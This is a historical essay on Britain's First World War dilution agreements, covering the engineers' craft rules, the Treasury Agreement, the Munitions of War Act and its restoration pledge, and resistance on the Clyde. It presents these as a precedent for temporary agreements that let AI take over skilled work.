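# Britain's wartime dilution agreements of 1915–1919 as a precedent for temporary AI automation deals

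## What was dilution, and what did skilled engineers stand to lose?

Dilution was the British practice during the First World War of giving work reserved for skilled craftsmen to less skilled men, women or boys, usually after splitting the job or changing the machine. In 1915, with the army short of shells, the craft unions in engineering agreed to allow it for as long as the war lasted. In return, the government and the employers promised to restore the old workshop rules afterwards, and in 1919 Parliament passed the Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act to hold employers to that promise.

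An agreement that let AI systems take over skilled tasks for a limited time would follow the same pattern. Workers would give something up at once, and would get it back only if somebody could establish, perhaps years later, what the earlier arrangement had been and make the employer return to it. British engineering went through this whole sequence, from the first request to the attempt at restoration.

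### The rules of the craft

The main union concerned was the Amalgamated Society of Engineers (ASE), which dated from 1851 and organised fitters, turners and other skilled metalworkers. For much of its history, it did not negotiate its rules. According to Weekes's *The Amalgamated Society of Engineers 1880–1914* (1970), the union's London district committee revised its trade regulations every year and sent them to each employer of ASE members, with a covering letter explaining that the members had to obey them. The 1889 version set a 54-hour week, with overtime at time and a quarter for the first two hours and time and a half after that. Weekes found no record of bargaining with the London employers.

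If a firm broke a regulation, the committee called a special meeting and summoned witnesses, often including the foreman, who might well be a member himself. If the employer persisted, the ASE could move its men to jobs elsewhere, a tactic that hurt small firms but was ineffective against large ones. In Barrow-in-Furness, where the armaments firm Vickers dominated the town, the committee relied on shop stewards, workers who monitored compliance with the rules inside each shop. Its 1897 instructions required stewards to check that newcomers joined the union, inspect pay slips to see that men received the district rate and did not work excessive overtime, and watch for other trades taking over engineers' work.

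Apprenticeship controlled entry to the trade. During the dispute of 1897, the engineers wanted no more than one apprentice for every three journeymen (qualified craftsmen). Other rules reserved particular lathes and milling machines for qualified men, and demarcation separated the trades, so that a plumber did not do a fitter's job. The union also resisted systematic overtime and piecework (payment by the item). Members who did accept piecework often deliberately limited their earnings to about one and a half times the ordinary wage. *British Labor Conditions and Legislation* (Hammond, 1919) reports that they did so because they feared the employer would cut the price per piece once they showed how fast they could work.

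The 1919 Act used the neutral term "trade practices" for these rules. Critics called many of them restrictive practices, and the rules were partly meant to keep skilled labour scarce and therefore well paid.

The craft rules had no basis in statute. Parliament had legalised trade unions and, in the Trade Disputes Act 1906, had shielded them from claims for damages over strikes, but it had never specified who could run a lathe. When the Munitions of War Act 1915 suspended the craft rules, its wording, quoted by Hammond, covered any "rule, practice, or custom not having the force of law" that tended to restrict production or employment. A rule survived in a workshop for as long as the men there could deter employers from breaking it.

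### The lockout of 1897–98

Employers had disputed the rules for decades. In 1889 the gunmaker Maxim-Nordenfelt announced that it would introduce piecework at its works in Erith and Crayford, near London, and put unskilled labourers on machines wherever it saw fit. The ASE's general secretary, Robert Austin, replied publicly that members would not work with unskilled men who had neither served an apprenticeship nor spent five successive years on the machines. He called this "not a demand, but a right", arguing that engineers had made the machines and their cutting tools. Workers went on strike, but the firm kept up production without them, and the strike had collapsed by the following spring.

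New machine tools intensified the quarrel. Capstan and turret lathes, universal milling machines and surface grinders took over work that turners had long done on the general-purpose centre lathe, and many of them needed less skill to produce good work. In August 1896 some 500 fitters and turners at a Hull shipbuilder struck over one semi-skilled man working one machine. George Barnes, by then the ASE's general secretary, told members that "to lose control of the machine" was largely to lose control of the trade. The employers, who formed a national federation that year, answered that the machines were their property and they would choose who worked them.

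The engineers disagreed about what they were defending. Barnes and most of the union's executive would have settled for the skilled rate of pay on a disputed machine, whoever ran it. At a conference in Carlisle in June 1897, all but three of the delegates voted against that policy and for keeping the machines in skilled hands. A fixed rate removes the employer's saving from hiring somebody cheaper, but the craftsman may still lose the job to a newcomer on the same wage. Reserving the machine for skilled men protects his job, but sometimes ties up a skilled man on work that does not need one. Weekes gives an example from 1907, when two members of the ASE executive inspected a Sheffield works that the union had accused of putting labourers on machines. They reported that the work did not really require skilled men and that it would be hard to keep members on it.

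The open dispute began over working hours in July 1897, when a joint committee of London unions started withdrawing men from firms that refused the eight-hour day. The employers' federation gave notice to a quarter of the unions' members in its firms, and the ASE responded by calling out the other three quarters. Members of several unions and some non-union men rejected the employers' first terms by 68,966 votes to 752. By late January 1898 the dispute had lasted 29 weeks, the unions had dropped the eight-hour demand, and outside donations were falling. The members then accepted slightly softened terms by 28,588 votes to 13,927 and returned to work on 31 January.

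The softening did not extend to machines. Under the terms printed in the *Otago Witness* (1898), *The Engineers' Strike*, employers had full discretion to appoint the men they considered suitable to work a machine and to set the conditions. They could take on any number of apprentices, and every firm in the federation could use piecework. A union with a complaint had to take it through local and then national talks while work continued. According to a cable in the Christchurch *Star* (1898), *The Engineers' Lock-Out*, the men had by the end conceded the employers' choice of equipment and asked only for control of the wages on particular machines, which they did not get.

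On paper this was close to a total defeat for craft control. The outcome in the workshops was more mixed. Weekes shows that the district committees tried to carry on by their old methods and that resistance passed to the shop stewards. The rules that remained in 1914 therefore probably varied a good deal between works, depending on local union strength. A promise to restore "pre-war practice" would thus mean different rules in different works, including some that the federated employers had refused to recognise in 1898.

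### How dilution worked

A simplified example is an engineering shop with its first order for artillery shells. The shell body arrives as a rough, hollow steel forging. A skilled turner with a centre lathe can machine it from start to finish. He reads the drawing, grinds his cutting tools, sets the speed, turns the outside to size and bores out the cavity. Then he cuts the screw thread for the fuse and the groove for the copper band that will grip the rifling of the gun, measuring as he goes.

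Under dilution the firm divides that sequence into separate operations and gives each its own machine. One woman turns the outside of shells all day, on a lathe with a fixed tool and a stop that ends the cut in the right place. The next worker only bores, and another only cuts the thread. Each checks the piece with a gauge that it either fits or doesn't, so nobody at the machine has to read a drawing or a scale. A newcomer can learn one of these operations in a few weeks. The shop still needs craftsmen to set the machines, make the tools and gauges and deal with breakdowns, but far fewer of them for each shell.

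The workers brought in this way were known as dilutees. Armstrong Whitworth, one of the largest engineering firms in the country, put lace makers, cotton operatives and silversmiths on skilled jobs at its Elswick works, and the engineers there gave notice of a strike in response. Whole firms also changed trade. Yates, in *The Woman's Part*, mentions a gramophone manufacturer producing fuses and pencil makers making shrapnel. Some of this happened before any national agreement. By February 1915, the number of women in the engineering trades was already about a quarter higher than the 21,000 of the 1911 census, according to Board of Trade estimates cited by Hammond.

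### Too few shells and too few engineers

Trench warfare used up shells faster than anyone had planned for, and the British army was short of them from the autumn of 1914. In May 1915, *The Times* blamed a failed attack at Aubers Ridge in northern France on a lack of high-explosive shells. The scandal helped bring down the Liberal government and led to a new Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George.

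Meanwhile the army had been recruiting the people who could have made the shells. Enlistment was voluntary until January 1916 and took little account of a man's trade. A fifth of all engineers had enlisted by July 1915, according to the historian Chris Wrigley in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, and in June the munitions factories were some 14,000 workers short. Few unemployed workers were left to fill these jobs. In the trades covered by state unemployment insurance, the unemployment rate fell from 6.2 per cent in August 1914 to less than one per cent by the following June.

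This gave the engineers who remained great bargaining power, since employers could not replace them and a stoppage would soon affect supplies to the front. But that power was awkward to use, because a union that insisted on its rules seemed to be keeping shells from soldiers. Both the engineers' power and the pressure on them were evident in December 1914, when the Engineering Employers' Federation asked the unions to set aside their rules on unskilled, female and non-union labour, on demarcation and on overtime. The federation guaranteed the standard rates of pay and a return to the old conditions at the end of the war.

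The unions refused, and Hammond records their reasons. The guarantee would bind only firms in the federation, so the unions thought it would be inadequate unless the government promised to enforce it. They also expected that there would be more workers than jobs after the war, which would strengthen the employers' position and push wages down despite any guarantee. The unions proposed instead spreading war contracts to firms that had none, moving men from works on short time, and bringing skilled engineers back from the army. The employers said they were disappointed that their offer "to assist the country" had met with no response, which the men reasonably took as a slur on their patriotism. By 1916 the government had adopted practically all of the unions' suggestions, but dilution went ahead too.

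H. J. Tennant, the under-secretary for war, then appealed to Labour members in Parliament to get the unions to relax their rules. The Spectator approved, noting that Tennant had limited the request to the period of the war. It also reported the trade unionist John Ward's reply that if women did men's work at ordinary women's wages, they might supplant the men when peace came. In March 1915 Parliament gave the government power to take over factories and regulate employment in them. The next day ministers invited the unions to the Treasury, where the two sides negotiated the first of the 1915 pledges.

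The obvious risks were to wages and jobs after the war. Sidney and Beatrice Webb, the historians of British trade unionism, thought more was at stake. In a passage reproduced by the TUC, the unions' national federation, they wrote that the government was asking for the "entire network" of conditions that generations of workers had built up. One can also infer from the unions' reasons for refusing in December that these customs would be hard to restore once suspended, because they rested on bargaining strength. After several years of dilution, a firm would own the new machines, know how to split the job and have trained dilutees within reach. The craftsmen would then have to re-establish their rules when their skills were less scarce than before.

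### Sunset, reversion and baseline

Three terms help in taking such a bargain apart. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | In a wartime workshop | In an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Ends a permission or a protection on a set date or event | "The firm may put dilutees on its turret lathes until the war ends." | "The publisher may use an AI system for first-draft translations until 31 December 2028." |
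| Reversion clause | States what must be put back when a temporary permission ends | "The firm shall then again employ only qualified turners on those lathes." | "Staff translators shall then again produce all first drafts." |
| Baseline | The earlier state of affairs to which a reversion clause refers | "The practice of this machine shop on 4 August 1914." | "The duties and staffing of the translation desk on 1 January 2027." |

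A sunset clause can favour either side, depending on what it ends. The one in the table ends the employer's permission, so the workers benefit when it takes effect. If the publisher could instead use the AI system indefinitely but promised not to dismiss any translator before the end of 2028, the clause would end the translators' protection while the publisher kept the system.

The Munitions of War Act 1915 was emergency legislation that put time limits on both the suspension of craft rules and the employers' duty to restore them. The suspension was to end with the war, and, as Hammond explains, the duty bound the owners of munitions works for only twelve months afterwards. An employer who restored the old practices for a year, or stalled for a year, would then have owed the engineers nothing further under the Act.

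## What exactly did the 1915 agreements promise?

The Munitions of War Act took most of its restoration terms from promises that employers and ministers had already made. A government committee drafted the main promise in February 1915 as a form for contractors to sign. The unions then reached three agreements in March, and Parliament gave much of their content legal force in July.

### The employers' promises

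The Committee on Production in engineering and shipbuilding, chaired by Sir George Askwith, the government's Chief Industrial Commissioner, wanted more women making shells and fuses, and no strikes or lockouts on government work. It also asked craftsmen to stop holding down their piecework earnings. In exchange, firms were to promise not to respond to higher earnings by cutting the price per piece, although they could still cut it if they changed the machinery. Dilution often involved new machinery, so this exception gave craftsmen the least protection when they were most likely to need it.

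To protect the unions' rules in general, the committee drafted an undertaking for firms to sign, which Hammond prints in full. The firm declared that any departure from its pre-war practice "shall only be for the period of the war". No change was to weaken the position of the workers or their unions in "the resumption and maintenance after the war" of the old rules. If the firm had to readjust its staff after the war, it would give priority to men it had employed at the outbreak who were now in the forces or still working for it. Firms were to address the form to the government, which would hold it on the unions' behalf. The promise would therefore be between each firm and its customer, the government, and the ASE would not be a party to it.

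Engineers at Armstrong Whitworth's Elswick works got more specific terms when they threatened to strike over the lace makers and silversmiths. The firm agreed to pay the district rate for each job, whoever did it, and to let the unions inspect the newcomers' credentials and work. It would also list the newcomers by name and dismiss them at the end of the war. Every member of the Engineering Employers' Federation would receive the list, with instructions never to employ anybody on it. These terms were harsh on the dilutees, but compliance would have been easy to check, because anyone could see whether a named man was still at his machine. The agreement was provisional. Hammond notes that most of its main terms later entered the Munitions Act in some form, but the blacklist did not.

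On 5 March the Engineering Employers' Federation signed the Shells and Fuses Agreement with the ASE and some smaller craft unions. Until the war ended, it allowed employers to put semi-skilled men and women on repetitive work on shells and fuses. This was the first national agreement on dilution in engineering, but it covered only those two products. Firms outside the federation had not signed it, and neither had the government, whose guarantee the unions had wanted since December.

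### The Treasury Agreement

The government entered negotiations with the unions on 17 March, when Lloyd George, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Walter Runciman, President of the Board of Trade, met union leaders at the Treasury. The unions represented workers in engineering, shipbuilding, iron and steel, woodworking, transport, wool, and boots and shoes, as well as general labourers. Employers did not take part. The Miners' Federation withdrew after the first day because it refused even to discuss compulsory arbitration.

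Lloyd George asked the unions to accept arbitration and relax their rules, and proposed to limit profits in return. He admitted that it would be very difficult to ask this of labour without that limit. Seven of the union leaders worked out terms with Lloyd George and Runciman, who signed for the government on 19 March. Arthur Henderson and William Mosses signed for the unions.

The unions were to give up strikes on war work and relax any practice that held back munitions output. Disputes that the parties could not settle would go to the Committee on Production, a single arbitrator, or a court on which labour and employers were equally represented.

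In return, the government would require every contractor and subcontractor on war work to give the undertaking about pre-war practice, including the words "shall only be for the period of the war". Firms would also have to pay semi-skilled men who took over skilled work the usual district rate, and keep a record of departures from pre-war practice. Where practicable, they would give workers notice of a change and a chance to discuss it.

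Lloyd George called the document "the great charter for labor", but the labour writer G. D. H. Cole, quoted by Hammond, thought it weakened trade unionism. It did not yet commit the unions to anything. The Spectator (1915) reported that the labour representatives had agreed only "to recommend" the scheme, and Henderson said it had no binding force until the unions concerned had considered it. The TUC's *Wartime revolution in trade union conditions* also notes that the representatives had no power to commit the whole movement.

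Employers were not bound directly either, since they had not been at the conference. The government had to bring them in through its contracts, and it was unclear what it could do if one refused to cooperate. In the Commons on 20 April, the Labour MP Will Thorne asked what power the government had over a contractor who would not go to arbitration (Hansard, 1915). "I will consider that," Lloyd George answered, adding that he had no doubt the government could "bring pressure to bear".

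The government could put mainly commercial pressure on employers. As the main customer for munitions, it could threaten to take its orders elsewhere, but it needed the shells badly enough to make this difficult. The threat would be weaker still after the war, when employers were due to restore pre-war practices and the orders stopped.

### The engineers' separate terms

The ASE's representatives refused to endorse the Treasury Agreement. They felt that it did too little to safeguard their members, and it left out the limit on profits that Lloyd George had proposed. Their refusal mattered because the ASE was so strong in the munitions factories. On 25 March the two ministers met them again and accepted five additions:

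- The government intended to make arrangements with the important engineering and shipbuilding firms to limit their profits, so that the state would gain from the relaxed rules.
- The relaxation applied only to war work and only during the war.
- Workers could ask the government to certify that a job really was needed for the war.
- If a firm introduced an invention that had not existed before the war, pre-war practice on the "most nearly analogous" work would determine who operated it afterwards.
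- The government would "use its influence" to have the previous conditions restored in every case.

With these additions, the ASE's representatives signed.

The clause on inventions dealt with a problem that the general promise had missed. Suppose that in 1916 a firm installed a new type of automatic lathe. No pre-war rule would cover it, so a promise to restore the old rules would not settle who should run it. Under the ASE's clause, if turners had done the nearest equivalent work before the war, they would get the new lathe. An employer could reply that the nearest equivalent was a simpler machine that semi-skilled men already ran in 1914, but the union would at least have a claim to argue. *The Industrial Peril* (1915), a cable in the Christchurch newspaper *Press*, reported the terms on profits, war work and the government's influence, but did not mention inventions.

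The clause on profits was only a statement of intent. Runciman tried and failed to negotiate limits with the heads of the munitions firms, and the workers would not carry out the agreement until profits were limited. Strikes also continued. According to Hammond's figures, 44 new disputes began across British industry in April and 63 in May, when they affected about 48,000 people. Most were about wages, and engineering was among the industries most involved.

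### What the July Act changed

Lloyd George became Minister of Munitions in June and put proposals for legislation to a conference of munitions union leaders. A majority accepted them, while a minority opposed compulsory arbitration. The miners and cotton workers had no representatives there. The Munitions of War Act became law on 2 July.

The Act allowed the minister to declare any establishment doing munitions work a controlled establishment. That declaration suspended restrictive trade practices there, and the law treated the owner as having promised to carry out the restoration terms in the Act's second schedule, whether or not he had signed anything. In *Employers and Workmen* (1917), Fyfe, a Glasgow judge who chaired munitions tribunals, called such an owner "a statutory party to this bargain" between the government and the unions.

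| Term | Treasury and ASE agreements, March 1915 | Munitions of War Act, July 1915 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on war work | Union leaders recommend giving them up | Illegal, unless the Board of Trade leaves a reported dispute unreferred for 21 days |
| Restoration | Contractors give an undertaking; the government will "use its influence" | A legal duty on owners of controlled establishments, with fines of up to £50 |
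| Profits | The government intends to arrange limits with important firms | The state takes profits more than a fifth above the pre-war average |
| Starting point for the record of departures | Conditions at the time of the agreement | Conditions when the establishment became controlled |
| New inventions | The nearest pre-war work determines who operates them | No specific provision |

The duty to restore was now law, a large advance on a promise to use influence. But the maximum fine for breaching it was £50, which was small for a big armaments firm. A worker who persuaded a colleague to keep to a suspended rule faced the same maximum, nearly six months' pay for a craftsman earning £2 a week. Workers also had to give up their rules as soon as the establishment became controlled, while the employer's main obligation was not due until the war ended.

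Strikers could be fined up to £5 a day. The government could also extend the strike ban to other industries by royal proclamation, and on 13 July it did so for a dispute in the South Wales coalfield. The miners had left the Treasury conference to avoid compulsory arbitration, but less than four months later some of them became subject to it, and they went on strike despite the ban. According to UK Parliament's *Munitions of War Act 1915*, strikes continued in Britain throughout the war.

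Under the limit on profits, a firm could keep its average net profit from the two financial years before the war, plus a fifth. Everything above that went to the Exchequer. A firm that had averaged £10,000 could keep £12,000, so if it made £30,000 in a year of war, the state took the other £18,000. Hammond says instead that the owner could keep a fifth of the excess over the prewar average, which would let this firm keep £14,000 in total, but the text of the Act printed by Fyfe supports the lower figure.

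In practice a firm might keep more than the limit, because the ministry's rules allowed adjustments for exceptional wear and tear and for capital spent specially on munitions work, taking into account what new plant would be worth to the owner when control ended. The limit addressed the engineers' complaint that employers would profit during the war from their sacrifice. It did not cover the lasting advantage of owning machines that needed less skill, and it would end with control, just as that advantage began to matter.

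### The pledge as a contract

A contract to restore earlier conditions needs to specify when the duty to restore them begins, what those conditions were, and who can demand their return. The schedule had only nine short paragraphs and was weak on all three points.

The permission to depart from the old practices lasted for "the period of the war", but the Act did not define when the war ended. The end could mean the ceasefire, the signing of a peace treaty, its ratification or a date fixed by the government, and these could be months or years apart. Until the war ended in law, an employer could argue that restoration was not yet due.

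The Act's lifetime also depended on this date. It was to last only as long as the Ministry of Munitions, which might close before any firm had restored its pre-war practices. On 1 July, the day before the Act became law, Lloyd George moved an amendment that kept Part I in force for twelve months after the war for disputes about restoration (Hansard, 1915). Part I contained the arbitration procedure, but the clause that made it an offence to break the undertaking was in Part II. An amending Act in January 1916 removed the reference to Part I, so that the whole Act would continue for such disputes.

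Restoration meant returning to pre-war practice, but firms had to record only the changes made after their establishment became controlled. If a firm put women on its turret lathes in February 1915 and came under control in September, the union could demand that the firm reverse the change, but the firm had no duty to record it, because women were already working the lathes when control began. The earliest changes were therefore the most likely to be missing from the record. The schedule also gave only the government's representative, not the unions, the right to inspect the record.

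The agreements promised that semi-skilled men who took over skilled work would receive the usual district rate for that class of work, which protected the craftsmen as well as the newcomers. The admission of women was not to "affect adversely the rates customarily paid for the job", which protected the rate without plainly saying that each woman would receive it. If demarcation changes or the arrival of less skilled workers reduced the earnings of the men who normally did the work, the employer had to make adjustments so that those men could maintain their earnings.

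In October 1915 the ministry issued more detailed recommendations, which became compulsory after the 1916 amendment. Semi-skilled and unskilled men doing the same work as a craftsman would get the same time rates and piece prices. The ministry recognised equal pay for equal output for women on payment by results. Women paid by the hour had less protection, and UK Parliament's page records the concern that their lower wages would harm the position of skilled men returning from the war.

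Dilution also made the guarantee hard to apply. A turner had a customary rate for machining a shell, but there might be no rate for a worker who only cut the thread. Hammond reports many difficulties in securing equal pay for women where firms had brought in automatic machinery.

The schedule gave priority in re-employment to men whom the firm had employed at the outbreak of war, provided that they had since served in the forces or were still with the firm when it became controlled. This excluded dilutees hired after August 1914. Read literally, it also excluded some craftsmen. A fitter who left one munitions works for another in early 1915, before his old employer came under control, would have priority at neither. The schedule only put other workers ahead of the dilutees when the firm readjusted its staff, whereas the Elswick agreement had required the dilutees' dismissal.

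The last paragraph of the schedule stated that, apart from the priority in re-employment, nothing in it "shall prejudice the position of employers or persons employed after the war". An employer could cite this against the second paragraph's promise that the unions would be able to resume their rules. More plausibly, it meant that both sides would return to the rights they had held in 1914. But even on that reading, once the federated firms had complied with the schedule, they could again claim the right to choose who worked a machine, as they had since 1898.

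**New machinery.** The schedule applied to practices, rules and customs, but did not require a firm to remove a machine or recombine a divided job. An employer could restore the rule that only turners worked the centre lathes after replacing most of those lathes with machines the rule did not cover. The ASE had foreseen this in March, but its clause on inventions was left out of the schedule. The union still had the clause with ministers' signatures on it, but the only backing for it was their promise to use the government's influence.

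**Workplaces outside the Act.** The legal duty to restore pre-war practices applied to controlled establishments, and a firm became one only by the minister's order. By February 1917, 4,285 establishments were controlled, with about two million workers. Uncontrolled firms could also do munitions work, and the minister could treat the non-munitions part of a works as a separate establishment. If an uncontrolled firm brought in dilutees with the union's consent, its workers had to rely on whatever undertaking the firm had given to the government or to them. The Act gave them no way to enforce that undertaking after the war.

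## What happened to the promise while the war lasted?

Dilution made little progress in 1915. The Munitions of War Act had suspended the craft rules in controlled establishments, but employers still had to put newcomers on the lathes despite the men's objections. In December Lloyd George told the Commons that employers "must really face the local Unions", because the state could not intervene until they did. The Worker (1916), a newspaper for engineering workers on the Clyde, reprinted the remark and argued that dilution was delayed because skilled men were certain it would permanently benefit the employers and harm themselves.

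In September 1915 the ministry had already sent the owners of controlled establishments Circular 129, which Hammond quotes, setting out who should do which work. Skilled men were to do only work that less skilled men or women could not do efficiently. Women were to do every class of work that suited them, as far as practicable, and semi-skilled and unskilled men would do the rest. A turner's claim to a lathe had rested on his apprenticeship under the craft rules, but under the circular it lasted only until the firm found that somebody with less training could do the job.

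In October the ministry added circulars on wages. One of these, L2, recommended £1 a week for women aged 18 and over who were paid by time for work that men had customarily done. A woman who took over the work of a fully skilled tradesman was to be paid his rate, but she could seldom claim it once the firm had split his job.

### Surveying a workshop

From August 1915 the ministry had three commissioners in each of 43 munitions districts. They visited works, found out what labour each employer needed and planned with him where women and unskilled men could replace or supplement craftsmen. In January 1916 the government sent special Dilution Commissioners to the Clyde and the Tyne, two centres of skilled engineering where opposition was strong.

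An invented pump factory with forty turners shows how such a survey could apply the circular. The commissioners and the manager go through the machine shop job by job and find twelve turners who only machine one size of flange, which a newcomer could learn to do in a few weeks. The firm hires women for those lathes and moves the twelve men to toolmaking and to irregular work that still needs a craftsman. Where castings are too heavy for the women to lift, labourers take over the machines or the firm installs a hoist. Before making these changes, the firm should give the workers notice and a chance to discuss them where practicable. Afterwards, it should enter the changes in its record of departures.

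The ministry lent firms experienced women to demonstrate the work, and its schools trained more than 25,000 people during 1915 and 1916, in courses of 30 to 100 hours. A woman generally needed about six weeks to learn to set up her own machine as well as run it. According to Hammond, even the longer courses taught one type of machine and did not aim at all-round skill.

Much of the commissioners' work was negotiation. Lynden Macassey, who chaired the Clyde commission, wrote after the war that he had held some 3,000 conferences with employers' organisations and trade union bodies in his various wartime posts. In *Labour Policy—False and True* (1922), he credited the "national genius for compromise" with repeatedly averting an industrial catastrophe. He was not a neutral witness, since he had been the government's negotiator and wrote the book largely to oppose the Labour Party's programme.

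### Resistance on the Clyde

The best-organised opposition came from the Clyde Workers' Committee, an unofficial group made up mostly of shop stewards from the Glasgow engineering works. When Lloyd George visited the city at Christmas 1915, the men at Weir's declined to listen to him. He agreed to meet 26 delegates from the committee, four of them women. J. W. Muir presented their case, and The Worker's *The Clyde Workers' Committee and Mr Lloyd George* (1916) printed it as close to verbatim as possible.

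Muir said that dilution had been going on since the Industrial Revolution, and that it simplified work and raised output. He did not object to it in principle. His objection was that the employers would keep the gains. A woman on £1 a week cost 18 to 20 shillings less than the craftsman she replaced, and he did not believe that any employer would give up that saving. In an exchange with Lloyd George, he compared the government's guarantee to a promise to enlist, which, according to a recruiting poster on the Glasgow trams, was worthless until the man formally attested.

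Muir replied that the government could not keep its promise even if it meant to. At most, it could pass a law compelling employers to return to pre-war conditions, and it would have to limit that law to "a twelvemonth or two years". When the law expired, employers would still have their wartime experience, and workers would be less free to resist than before the war. Muir therefore wanted the government to take over industry outright and give organised labour an equal share in management. Lloyd George answered that such a revolution was impossible in the middle of a war.

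The committee did not get nationalisation, but at one works its members briefly got some control over dilution. William Beardmore and Company's Parkhead Forge accepted a dilution scheme early in 1916. In February the Liberal MP William Pringle asked whether the scheme's terms let a committee of shop stewards supervise it. Christopher Addison, parliamentary secretary to the Ministry of Munitions, answered that there had been an arrangement of that kind but "not in the form of an agreement", as Hansard (1916) records. Any power the stewards had under it therefore depended on the firm's goodwill.

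It did not last long. In March the firm denied David Kirkwood, the stewards' convener, access to the new women workers. According to TUC Library's *Resistance to "dilution"*, stewards at Beardmore's and three other munitions factories then went on strike. The authorities deported leading stewards without trial from Glasgow to other parts of the country. In a separate case, the courts jailed Muir and the committee's chairman, William Gallacher, over an article in *The Worker*.

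Historians have disagreed about whether the Clyde stewards were revolutionaries or craftsmen defending a privilege. Baillie (2002), in *The Women of Red Clydeside*, finds more cooperation between the men and the women than earlier accounts did, and attributes the deportations to class confrontation, not craft conservatism. The Parkhead dispute fits that reading fairly well, because Kirkwood wanted to talk to the women and the management stopped him. But Muir also raised an ordinary craft grievance in his speech, the fear that cheaper workers would pull down the skilled man's wage.

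After the deportations, dilution on the Clyde moved quickly. In June 1916 the commissioners signed what the Dominion's *The Labour Troubles on the Clyde* (1916) called a "far-reaching agreement" with the men's representatives. According to an official announcement in the Dominion's *Clyde and Tyneside Workers* (1916), the area had 300 controlled engineering and shipyard establishments, and by August the commissioners had established dilution at 150 of the largest and introduced 14,000 women. Most of the women were in general engineering and did not work on shells. The principal shipyard trades on both rivers had also agreed to dilution, and members of different trades were doing one another's work.

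### How many dilutees?

Most of the wartime figures count women, not dilutees. They leave out the labourers and boys who moved up to skilled work, and include many women whose jobs no craftsman had ever done. Hammond gives these totals, which overlap and do not add up to a single number:

| Date | Workplaces or work covered | Women and girls |
|---|---|---|
| July 1914 | Metal and chemical trades, without government-owned works | 210,000 |
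| July 1917 | The same trades | 616,000 |
| July 1914 | Government-owned establishments | 2,000 |
| July 1917 | Government-owned establishments | 204,000 |
| February 1917 | The 3,934 controlled establishments that sent in returns | About 368,000, or 21 per cent of their workers |
| October 1917 | All munitions work, official estimate | 700,000 |
| April 1918 | Munitions factories, according to Winston Churchill, then Minister of Munitions | 750,000 |

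Boys under 18 made up another 11 per cent of the workers in the controlled establishments. They mattered because replacement often happened in two steps. A firm that lost a turner put a partly trained boy on his lathe and gave the boy's old job to a woman. The woman then counted as a war worker in the statistics, but the boy was doing the craftsman's work.

A large share of the women worked in places that had not existed before the war. By December 1915 the government had built 33 state factories and was building another 23. In February 1917 the largest group of women in the national factories, 77,000, worked in filling factories, where they loaded shells with explosive, which had never been a turner's job. The projectile factories, which made the shell bodies, employed 52,000 women. Their case is less clear because turners had machined shells before the war, though a new factory laid out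 for repetition work had no turner for a woman to replace.

During the first two years, women worked mainly on repetition jobs, using machines that turned out one standard part. In 1915 the British Association for the Advancement of Science reported that women in many industries were working on processes that only men had done before, but that the extent of this was "inconsiderable". By August 1915, though, women in some factories were carrying out all 21 operations in making a large high-explosive shell. A year later, most of the 14,000 women in the Clyde figures were in general engineering, which suggests that dilution was by then reaching much further into the craftsmen's ordinary work.

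When a woman worked a pre-war lathe in a pump factory, she had a turner's old place, and the union could ask for it back under the promise of restoration. A national filling factory had no pre-war jobs to restore, and its wartime jobs would probably disappear when demand for shells fell. The ASE therefore had far fewer than 750,000 jobs at stake, but nobody could tell how many without a list of what had changed in each workshop.

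### The record of departures

The record of departures was supposed to be that list, and each controlled employer wrote his own. Under the procedure Addison described to the Commons on 4 January 1916, the employer made three copies, kept one and sent two to the Ministry of Munitions, which passed one to the secretary of the National Labour Advisory Committee, a body of union leaders that advised the ministry. This went further than the Act, which had given only the government's representative a right to inspect the record. But the unions' copy still went to a national committee rather than to the men who could have said whether it was accurate.

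The Act required the record to state only "the nature of the departure". An invented example of an entry that might have met this requirement is: "Turret lathes, No. 2 machine shop. Women employed in place of men from 14 February 1916." The employer could leave out how many lathes there were, what the men had earned, whether the women did the whole job or only part of it, and whether the lathes were new.

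On the day of Addison's explanation, Pringle proposed a fuller record. His clause, printed in Hansard, would have obliged employers to enter:

- any new type of machine, method or arrangement of workers that came with a change in pay or conditions;
- the arrival in a department of workers of a different sex or class;
- changes in the division of work, piece prices, bonuses, time allowances or hours;
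- new or altered rules of employment;
- anything else that the minister chose to require.

Failure to keep the record, or to enter a departure in it, would have been an offence. For most of these items the clause also set the starting point at the declaration of war, so it would have covered changes that firms made between August 1914 and the date they came under control.

Pringle expected disputes after the war about what the old practice had been. Without a proper record, an arbitrator would have only the employer's word against the workman's. The Labour MP William Anderson, who seconded the clause, said workers feared employers would exploit the changes for private ends and keep them after the war. A written record would remove some of that suspicion.

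Addison thought the clause unworkable and said that the existing records protected the unions. He objected particularly to recording machinery. He said that if a new automatic lathe counted as a change of working conditions, the firm would have to consult its workers before installing it, and shell production would suffer. He added that some of the biggest engineering works would finish the war with "new and up-to-date and efficient machinery", which would be among the ministry's most enduring benefits. The House rejected the clause.

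His objection had some merit in January 1916, when the army needed shells at once. But it meant that the record would list the workers who had moved on to a machine, though not necessarily the machine that had made the move possible.

Nobody seems to have known how complete the records were. In June 1919, introducing the bill to restore pre-war practices, the Minister of Labour, Sir Robert Horne, said that he had looked through some of them and found between 30,000 and 40,000 cases of departure from those practices. He added, as Hansard reports, "I do not pretend we have anything like a complete list." That averages between seven and nine cases for each of the 4,285 establishments under control in early 1917. This seems few for works that had reorganised whole departments, although a single entry could have covered one lathe or a hundred.

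Horne also said that 75 per cent of the cases concerned women on machines that only men had worked before "and" other departures, such as broken demarcation lines, boys on men's work, and piece rates in place of time rates. The figure covers all of these together. Horne did not give a separate share for cases that involved women, and he did not describe the remaining quarter.

### Private work and the strikes of May 1917

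The 1915 bargain covered only war work, a limit the ASE had insisted on in its separate terms with ministers. The limit gave the engineers a rough way to tell whether their sacrifice was helping the army or their employer. According to Hansard, Addison confirmed in November 1916 that employers outside government control could also use the Treasury Agreement to introduce dilution on munitions work. But a firm making looms for an ordinary customer still had to observe the craft rules.

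Early in 1917 the government drafted a new Munitions Bill that would have extended dilution to private commercial work. The army needed more men, and many of the skilled engineers still in civilian life worked for commercial customers. The engineers had let newcomers on to their machines to supply the front and, as they saw it, that reason did not apply to private orders.

Dilution had also become tied to conscription. After a strike in Sheffield in November 1916, the government had let the craft unions exempt their own skilled members from military service, but it withdrew that arrangement in the spring of 1917. Hammond explains that a man in a protected occupation could lose his protection once a dilution officer found a satisfactory substitute. A craftsman who taught a woman to run his lathe was therefore making his own conscription more likely.

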